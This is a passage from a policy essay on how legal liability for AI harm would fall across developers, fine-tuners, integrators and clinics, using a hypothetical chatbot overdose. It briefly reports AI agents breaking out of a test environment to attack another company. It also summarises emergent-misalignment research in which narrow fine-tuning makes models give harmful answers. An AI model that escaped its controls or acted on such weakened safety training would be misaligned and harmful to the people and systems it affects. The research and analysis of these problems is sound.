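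The comparison is imperfect. *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the Court limited the duty to cases where the product *requires* an added part and the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous. It rejected a broader duty based on foreseeability alone. No image generator requires illegal training material, and the base model in the overdose case did not require training that weakened its warnings. Other courts could impose a broader duty, but *DeVries* does not require them to.

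*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) also starts from component law, but treats it as a source of factors to weigh, including each party's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each party took part in the outcome. Several of these factors could favor holding the integrator liable as easily as the developer, so component law does not support a general rule that the developer pays first, and legislation would have to create one.

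### The Future of Life Institute's two bills

Tsalidis's product liability bill classifies a frontier AI model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death or other serious harm if it ran without meaningful human control. The developer stops being the manufacturer only if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as such an alteration.

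The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective. If she did, she could collect the whole $1,000,000 from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the overdose, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to impose liability. The bill's definition of a deployer covers both the integrator and the clinic, so despite its focus on developers, the bill mainly gives the patient more parties to choose from. The defendants would then divide the loss according to how much each contributed to it, taking into account how much each knew about the model's risks. A developer could not use a contract to make a customer cover its share.

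The second bill, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), is much narrower and much harsher on developers. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with no need to prove carelessness or a defect. It applies only to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that legislators could change. Harm is catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill exempts integrators, deployers and users, although they remain liable under other laws.

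One overdose falls far below these thresholds, but the bill counts all injuries from a developer's models over any twelve months. Suppose the same flaw seriously injured patients at many clinics, each with a loss of $1,000,000. The developer would owe $500 million if there were 500 such patients, but the patients would get nothing under the bill if there were 499. Lawyers would fight hard over whether the chatbot had caused the last few injuries, and these could be the ones that show up only in statistics.

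The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies strict liability for frontier developers by comparing their work with blasting and storing explosives, where the law has long imposed it. It also argues that proving negligence or a defect is an "impossible burden" when a few laboratories hold the evidence.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

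Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability because a developer keeps the profits from a risky release while strangers bear much of the danger. He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that the developer pays for harm that occurs despite reasonable care.

Under the American Law Institute's current restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Few firms train frontier models, so training one probably meets the common usage condition. The risk condition is harder to meet because most uses of the technology are harmless. The institute's strict liability bill avoids the problem by having the legislature declare the activity abnormally dangerous.

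Because some disasters would be too large for the developer to pay for, Weil proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases in which a similar failure could have caused a catastrophe. Courts usually must find malice or recklessness before awarding such damages, but under this proposal they would not have to. The overdose would not qualify, but an AI agent that escaped a test and attacked another company's computers might. The proposal's weakness is that a court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened.

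### The bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law. According to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, a claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold.

The bill comes closest to setting an order in which the parties pay. According to the section-by-section summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a court would dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer would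 owe the same damages in its place and then seek the money from the developer.

In the overdose case, the clinic would drop out of the suit as long as a solvent developer remained. The integrator would probably stay in, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system. The bankrupt fine-tuner would also count as a developer. It is unclear from the summary whether the clinic must then be liable in its place when two other developers can pay.

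The bill gained two cosponsors in March 2026, but Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it in the Judiciary Committee in June. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers selected bills. As of August 3, it listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent.

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on AI agents that hack. In the best-known incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy responded by proposing an AI Agent Accountability Act. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.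 An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it a day later as a planned bill.

The proposal holds each party liable for its own fault, so it does not put the loss first on developers. According to LaCasse, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the senators to go further and make developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury.

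| Proposal | What a claimant must show | Who can owe damages | Would it cover the single overdose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsalidis's product liability bill | A defect that caused harm | Developers, distributors and deployers | Yes, if the model counts as frontier |
| Tsalidis's strict liability bill | Catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model | Frontier developers only | No |
| AI LEAD Act | One of four product claims | Developers, with deployers as stand-ins | Yes |
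| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking damage and the required fault | Developers and operators | No |

Other drafts are broadly similar. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released one that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would create a duty but would not necessarily compensate anyone.

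### The European Union's rule

The European Union has adopted a form of the developer-first view. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. Liability does not depend on carelessness, but the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, which the Directive's rules on evidence make somewhat easier.

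In Europe, the maker of a defective product is liable, and so is the maker of a component that caused the defect, if the product's manufacturer consented to including that component. If both are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from either. The clinic's own carelessness would not reduce what they owe the patient. If the overdose happened there, the patient could sue the integrator as manufacturer of the chatbot, the developer as manufacturer of the model inside it, or both. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself.

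One of the developer's possible defenses is that a component maker isn't liable if the product's defect is attributable to the design of the whole product or to the product manufacturer's instructions. The developer would blame the missing dose check, and the patient would answer that the model's own flaw produced the wrong dose. The text doesn't settle what happens when both contributed, so a court will probably have to decide.

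Another defense applies when the defect did not exist at the time of sale, but a manufacturer cannot use it for software or updates still under its control. A closed developer that updates its model every month will therefore rarely benefit from it. A third defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot rely on gaps in its own testing.

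A party that has paid the victim can seek recourse from the others, but national law decides how they split the loss. The Directive lets a product manufacturer agree by contract to give up recourse against a micro or small enterprise that supplies a defective software component. This could protect a small fine-tuner, whose share the integrator would then bear, but not a large model developer.

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. A state can, under certain conditions, withhold the defense for undiscoverable defects, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive. A developer might then be liable in one country but not in another for the same flaw in a model.

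The Directive compensates people but not companies, and it does not cover purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 and later withdrew it. A report Mozilla commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila recommends instead that, by default, everyone in the chain share responsibility when a claimant shows fault, with rules that make fault easier to prove. Courts and regulators would apply stricter regimes in some cases.

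### Unseen uses and open weights

Developers object that they should not be held responsible for uses they never see. The integrator knew that nurses would rely on its chatbot, while the developer may have known only that a customer was sending it text. If the developer covers its liability by charging all customers the same price, low-risk customers, such as the maker of a recipe app, help pay for accidents in hospitals.

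Supporters can reply that the developer can ask customers what they are building and charge medical ones more, and that contribution claims return the loss to whoever caused it. This is a good reply when customers are solvent and their trade is obviously risky, but it fails when the customer is bankrupt. In the first variant of the overdose, a developer with a tenth of the fault bore $600,000. Tsalidis's product bill makes matters worse for the developer by banning indemnities it might have negotiated in advance, though it could presumably still require its customers to carry insurance.

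Open-weight models are a harder case because their developer receives no usage fees over which to spread the loss. The usual answer is that the developer knew this when it chose to release the weights. Tsalidis's strict liability bill would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, including harm from models that others derive from the original.

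Foreseeability may not limit that liability much. People routinely strip the safeguards from open models, so a court could find most misuse foreseeable. The bill is also unclear about how its open-weight clause fits with its general rule, which makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models. If the clause replaces the general rule, a developer would face lighter liability for publishing its weights than for keeping them on its own servers, which is hard to justify. The European Directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may not qualify.

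Some widely used open models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, come from China, and an American judgment against a Chinese developer may be hard to collect. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. If the developer still could not be made to pay, the deployer would be liable in its place. With those models, the loss would in practice fall first on the clinic rather than the developer.

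### Care downstream and the cost to innovation

If the developer always pays, the integrator has less reason to add a dose check. Supporters answer that their proposals leave other claims available. An integrator exempt from the strict liability bill can still be sued for negligence, and the product liability bill makes it jointly liable. The objection is stronger against the AI LEAD Act, under which a court would dismiss a careless clinic from the federal case if it had neither modified nor intentionally misused the chatbot. The patient might still sue the clinic for negligence under state law, but she would have little reason to if a solvent developer were already paying her.

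Critics also warn that liability will slow American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act would set back the industry and the economy. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at the September hearing, Republican senators such as Joni Ernst stressed the danger of falling behind China. OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that is nearly the opposite of the institute's strict liability bill. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the Illinois bill would limit lawsuits over disasters involving, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports.

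The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act answer that innovation and safety are compatible. Sharkey adds that liability can be useful while regulators still know too little to write good rules, because lawsuits reveal information about risks. But Ramakrishnan calls relying only on liability after the fact to govern frontier AI "perverse" in some respects, because society depends on the same developers to discover the risks. He wants independent experts or government bodies to check their work before release.

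History supports both sides of the argument about innovation. American carmakers have faced negligence claims from people they never dealt with since *MacPherson v. Buick* in 1916, and the industry still grew enormously. But lawsuits in the 1980s helped drive several vaccine makers out of the US market, which led Congress to create the vaccine compensation program in 1986. Vaccine makers, like the developers in Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence, create benefits they cannot charge for. That makes the worry about innovation more serious for broad strict liability than for a rule limited to defective models, under which a developer can reduce its liability by fixing the defect.

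## Putting the loss first on the businesses that deploy or use the system

Under the opposite rule, the patient in the overdose case collects from the clinic first, and the clinic then pursues the firms that supplied it. Unlike a developer, the clinic cannot object that it never saw the use that went wrong, because it decided that nurses would take dosing advice from a chatbot and how much they would check that advice.

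### Why start with the business closest to the harm

The strongest reason for putting the loss first on these businesses is that they know the setting. Suppose the clinic's nurses ask the chatbot 5,000 dosing questions a year, of which 200 concern drugs that can kill at the wrong dose. The clinic knows which drugs those are, and at two minutes each, a second nurse could check all 200 answers in less than seven hours a year. A developer that sees only text from a customer can't easily tell which answers need a second check.

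The patient also knows who treated her. In the third variant of the overdose, nobody could identify the model that answered the nurse, but everyone knew which clinic gave the injection. Clinics usually carry malpractice insurance, so she is likely to be paid. The clinic also gains from the chatbot, perhaps by employing fewer pharmacists, so it seems fair for it to bear the cost when the chatbot fails.

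Hilbert would hold an integrator that deploys a system responsible for the system's application, audience, safeguards, warnings and promises. He imagines a chatbot that receives a prompt about a school shooting, followed by searches for a particular school's map and nearby gun shops. If the firm that built the chat interface had removed the memory between turns, so that the chatbot could not connect the requests, he would shift responsibility from the model's developer to that firm.

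### Treating the AI as an employee

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in *AI and Liability* (2026) that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company is liable for errors in summaries that its human writers produce, so it should also be liable for errors in summaries that an AI writes.

They warn that any other rule would reward companies for replacing people with software. Suppose a pharmacist costs a clinic $100,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost patients $50,000, while a chatbot costs $20,000 and its mistakes cost patients $200,000. The pharmacist is cheaper in total, at $150,000 against $220,000. But a clinic liable only for the pharmacist's mistakes would pay $150,000 for the pharmacist and $20,000 for the chatbot.

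The comparison with employees matters most when the clinic has done nothing wrong. In the second variant, the clinic was blameless because the integrator had assured it that software checked every dose. If a staff pharmacist had carelessly confirmed 50 milligrams, the clinic would still have owed the patient $1,000,000, since an employer's vicarious liability does not depend on its own fault. If the law treated the chatbot like the pharmacist, the clinic would owe the same amount. This approach might partly answer Hawthorne's question in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* of whether negligence law is adequate if careful use of AI agents still leaves a risk to third parties.

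Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that under English law, an organization generally cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person and so cannot be liable itself. A court could avoid the problem by asking whether a human who gave the same answer would have been negligent, but that would be a new rule.

The chatbot may also resemble an outside contractor more than an employee. Businesses are generally not liable for the negligence of independent contractors they chose carefully, and the clinic had no part in training the model. Supporters could reply that clinics don't train their pharmacists from scratch either, and that nobody sues a university when a graduate makes a mistake. That is fair, but thousands of copies of a model can all make the same mistake, which is not true of a university's graduates. Hilbert notes that agency law works well between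 a deployer and its AI, but that its application to the company that trained the model is unclear.

It can also be hard to say who deployed an agent. Schneier and Sanders discuss a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. Under their own principle, the customer who sent the agent shopping might have to pay.

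### A chatbot's words as the company's own

Courts have mostly held businesses liable on a simpler basis, treating the chatbot's output as the company's own statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. Another page of the airline's website said otherwise, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that idea and held that the customer had no reason to think one part of the website was less accurate than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

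A German case more closely resembles a real supply chain. The chatbot on a cosmetic treatment company's website wrongly described the company's two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, which the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the company said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate text from the website. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the error came from the question, the training data, missing safeguards or some combination.

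The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on May 12, 2026. After the complaint, the company had the chatbot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The judges inferred from the ease of this fix that the company controlled the chatbot. The court called the chatbot a technical means of communicating with customers and held that the chatbot's autonomy and opacity made no difference. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

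The best-known ruling came on May 28, when a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop its AI-written search summaries from associating two related publishing companies with scams. One summary began by affirming that a publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies, although none of the linked web pages made that connection.

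As Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), German law usually makes a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to the AI summaries because Google's system had organized the material in its own words and added new claims. The court also reasoned that people don't need AI summaries to use the internet, as they do search engines. And if Google were not liable for the new claims, the publishers might have no remedy, since they could not sue the linked websites for claims that never appeared there.

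Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline that readers can understand without opening the paper. It added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that the company planned to appeal.

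The Munich ruling offers only limited support for the deployer-first view. Google both built and ran the system, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. It relied on the fact that only Google could influence both the service and its algorithms. In the overdose case, the clinic controls whether nurses can use the chatbot, but the developer and fine-tuner control how it behaves. The Hamm ruling is better support because the court held the company liable for a chatbot that the company said someone else had built.

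DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Hamm and Air Canada decisions may show courts effectively imposing strict liability for chatbot statements, which somewhat overstates them. The Canadian tribunal found that the airline had been careless, while the Hamm court issued an injunction and awarded only €260 for the cost of a warning letter. The Munich order was also an injunction, and German law does not require fault for injunctions. A claim for a million dollars in damages would raise harder questions about fault and about which supplier should reimburse the company.

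English law might also hold developers liable. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a foundation model developer could count as the publisher of a defamatory statement if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication, even if it had only licensed its model.

### Duties that a business cannot delegate

Some duties stay with a business even when it gives the work to an independent contractor. The leading English case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a pupil who was badly injured in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence. It limited such duties to cases where a vulnerable person is in the defendant's care, has no control over how the defendant performs its duty, and suffers harm because a contractor was careless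 in a task the defendant had taken on.

The taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust with a faulty diagnostic tool uses this idea. The trust breaches its own duty, so the AI does not have to be a legal person, as it would for vicarious liability.

A trust might object that buying a tool is different from delegating a task, since it does not delegate injections to the company that makes its syringes. This objection is fairly weak for software that reads scans in place of a radiologist, but stronger for a chatbot that a nurse consults before deciding for herself. The patient would also have to show that someone in the supply chain was careless, so a non-delegable duty would not make the trust liable for every error. Such duties are rare, though they can also arise in prisons, care homes and schools.

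### Reaching a vendor through its customers

Agency law can also extend liability from the user of a system to its supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and said that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability, and Workday replied that it was not the employer.

Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's main claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their traditional hiring role to Workday. According to his complaint, Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others. This reasoning would not cover the maker of a spreadsheet that a manager uses to rank applicants herself.

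In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge let a case continue against an AI vendor on the theory that it was the agent of its customers, but did not decide whether it was liable. Hilbert wrongly describes the case as holding a company that deployed AI liable as the principal. An employer does not escape liability by using an agent, so the theory adds the vendor as a defendant without releasing the employer. It also lets an applicant bring one suit instead of more than 100.

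This theory would help the overdose patient less, because no comparable statute defines "clinic" to include the clinic's agents. She would have to show that the integrator was itself negligent or had sold a defective product.

### California's AB 316 and the RISE Act

AB 316, the 2025 California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper notes that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. The clinic could therefore blame the fine-tuner's training or the missing dose check, but it could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot acted autonomously.

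AB 316 protects victims from losing compensation because part of the fault is assigned to an AI system, which cannot pay. In California, each defendant generally owes only its own share of compensation for pain and other non-economic harm. Suppose $400,000 of the patient's $1,000,000 loss is non-economic. Without AB 316, if a jury assigned a quarter of the fault to the chatbot, she would lose $100,000. But AB 316 treats developers and users alike, so it does not support putting the loss first on either.

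The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would move liability toward users. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models, including known limitations, and keep it up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which was not among the enacted laws in Steptoe's August 2026 tracker.

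The argument for the RISE Act is that a professional with good information is better placed than a developer to judge one patient's case. That is persuasive if the information reaches the professional. In the overdose case, the developer could disclose in a published document that its model tends to accept false premises, but the nurse uses a product two firms further down the chain and may never see it. Under several liability, the patient in the first variant would recover $400,000 instead of $500,000 if the developer were immune. If the integrator also counted as a protected developer, she would recover only the clinic's $100,000.

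### Misuse, warnings and careless victims

Hilbert would ask whether a user's instructions dominated the harmful output and whether the user got around reasonable safeguards. A clinic employee who tricks the chatbot into helping with a poisoning meets both conditions. The nurse in the overdose case meets neither, because she made an ordinary mistake of the kind safeguards are supposed to catch. Even when a user deliberately misuses the system, Hilbert would keep a company liable if its safeguards were inadequate.

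A warning can shift responsibility to the user, but a general warning should shift only a little. A nurse who reads "AI can make mistakes" still doesn't know which answers to check. A warning that the model often accepts doses stated in the question would give her a reason to look this dose up. The Munich court observed that Google's summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide what a clear warning would have changed. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise businesses to tell users that a chatbot may be wrong. This can help against a claim for financial loss, but under English law a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury.

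Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the taskforce's finding that professionals may be liable both for using AI carelessly and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. A clinic therefore cannot always protect itself by banning the chatbot. It needs to judge which tasks the chatbot can handle and how closely to supervise it, which is difficult if its suppliers don't share their test results.

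The victim's own carelessness is separate from the user's. The overdose patient never saw the chatbot, so the nurse's lapse increases the clinic's share without reducing the patient's compensation. The Munich publishers were not users either, so they could hardly lose their claim because other people failed to check a search result.

The position changes if a patient asks a chatbot about her own medicine at home. If a jury finds her 20 percent at fault for ignoring the dose on the label, her $1,000,000 claim falls to $800,000. If it finds her 60 percent at fault, she recovers $400,000 in some American states and nothing in others. In England, the taskforce expects the result to depend heavily on the facts, including whether the user was a business and how far anyone verified the output. It seems right to expect less checking from a sick person at home than from a hospital, although the person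 nearest the accident may still get too much of the blame.

### Leaving the division to contract

Contracts could divide the loss before anything goes wrong. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that businesses dealing with each other can usually divide foreseeable risks better than courts. He imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each customer. A developer might offer a florist generous protection and a hospital much less, because the hospital's use is riskier. AI companies would receive a shield against tort claims in exchange for taking part.

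The advantages of contracts are that the parties can set a price for the risk and that business customers know in advance what compensation they will receive. Ball would have lawmakers set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and require developers to disclose basic test results. He excludes catastrophic risks, which he thinks may eventually need collective insurance.

The terms will be fair only if both sides can bargain, but a small clinic can rarely change a large supplier's standard contract. The table shows what could happen in the first variant if the clinic pays the patient $1,000,000 and then seeks contributions. As before, the fine-tuner is bankrupt, and the jury has assigned 30 percent of the fault to the integrator and 10 percent each to the developer and the clinic.

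| Contract terms | Clinic bears | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Integrator's liability to the clinic capped at $20,000 | $880,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Clinic covers all the integrator's losses, and integrator covers the developer's | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, a clinic with a tenth of the fault bears the entire loss. Colorado's ban on such indemnities would not help it, because the ban covers only discrimination claims. The clinic could refuse to sign, but if every supplier offers similar terms, it would have to do without the chatbot. That may be risky too, given the taskforce's view of professional negligence.

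A reader's comment below Ball's essay raises a more basic objection. Most liability proposals center on what a careless developer owes an injured outsider with whom it has no contract. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for third parties. That would work if the outsider could still sue when the promised amount was too low. But if the shield blocked her claim, two companies she had never dealt with could agree to pay her $50,000 for a $1,000,000 injury. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring enough cover for outsiders, but they would then be setting the compensation themselves, which was supposed to be done by contract.

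## When modifying a model moves responsibility to the fine-tuner

A fine-tuning firm changed the developer's model before the clinic used it. Fine-tuning can be seen as one customer's use of the developer's product, in which case the developer is still the maker of the model that answered the nurse. It can also be seen as making a new product, in which case the patient should pursue the fine-tuner. The second view would hurt her badly in the first variant of the overdose, because the fine-tuner is bankrupt. Leyi Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that current liability rules take the first view and so assign responsibility to a party other than the one in control.

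### What fine-tuning does to safety

Experiments since 2025 have shown that a little extra training can change how a model responds on subjects far from the one it was trained on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

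*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 others. The lower figure is the better guide, because the researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance and picked the eight for their interesting results. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared.

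The effect also varies by model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so consistently. Other training data can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 percent.

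A firm selling medical training would not knowingly use bad data, and the evidence on harmless data is more mixed. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite a study in which common, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent. But when Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, they found almost no emergent misalignment. These results may be compatible, since a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without becoming harmful in general. The fine-tuner's fault in the overdose case was weakened warnings, which is closer to the milder problem of fewer refusals.

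Domingues and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the base model. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with the same settings, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and dangerous content. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Some of that gap may have other causes, since Ministral also lost general ability and the training method may have adjusted fewer parts of the Qwen model. But the other six models also varied, from 0.079 to 0.306.

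Part of the cause of emergent misalignment seems to exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the misalignment to a pattern of internal activity already present in the base model. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict its alignment afterwards. A fine-tuner may therefore change a model's behavior more than it intended, but how much more depends partly on what the developer built.

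A careful fine-tuner can avoid much of the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of the models saved during training. On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. The researchers could not save such copies of GPT-4o, but making each training step much smaller removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

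In 2024, a fine-tuner that never tested for side effects could have answered a negligence claim by saying they were unexpected. It has little excuse now that Betley and colleagues have published their findings, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

### Three European thresholds

European law has three tests for when someone who modifies an AI product takes on a maker's duties. Two are in the AI Act, which regulates firms. The third is in the Product Liability Directive, which, unlike the Act, lets victims claim compensation.

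| Rule | What it covers | When the modifier takes on a maker's duties | What happens to the first maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | High-risk AI systems | Rebranding, substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose | It stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate |
| Commission guidelines on the AI Act | General-purpose models | A significant change, usually one that takes over a third of the original training compute | It remains the provider of the original model |
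| Product Liability Directive | Products, including software | Substantial modification outside the first maker's control | It can still be liable for a defect that was already there |

Article 25 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for grading students, which must pass a conformity assessment before sale. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. A provider can therefore reduce the number of later changes that count as substantial by covering more of them in the first assessment.

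The test covers one system at a time, so it can miss interactions like the one between the speech-to-text and sepsis models in Hopkins and colleagues' example. In a similar case from CERRE, a planned update to one hospital system may disrupt two others that rely on its risk scores, even though nobody has substantially modified any of the three.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 25 in July. It did not change the three triggers, but it specified what the first provider must give the new one. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The duty does not apply if the first provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a developer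 might avoid it with a sentence in its terms of use. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026.

The overdose fine-tuner trained a model and did not build a complete system, so the rules for general-purpose models fit it better. Slaughter and May explain that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these rules, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train the original.

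In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to pass that threshold only "in exceptional circumstances". Even then, they would have to document only their own changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who is responsible for changes below the threshold. This implies that the original developer is responsible for them, even though it did not make them.

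The Product Liability Directive has no compute threshold. A modification is substantial if it qualifies as such under product safety law. If that law sets no standard, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. Fine-tuning a model on medical data could easily qualify if it weakens the model's warnings.

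Two details limit how far this shifts liability. A modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product its modification did not affect, though this is hard to do for a neural network. The modification must also take place outside the original maker's control, and under the Directive, changes the maker authorized are within its control. A developer that sells fine-tuning through its own API may therefore have trouble arguing that a customer's changes were outside its control. The fine-tuner could still be liable as the maker of software it sells under its own name.

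### Whether compute tracks risk

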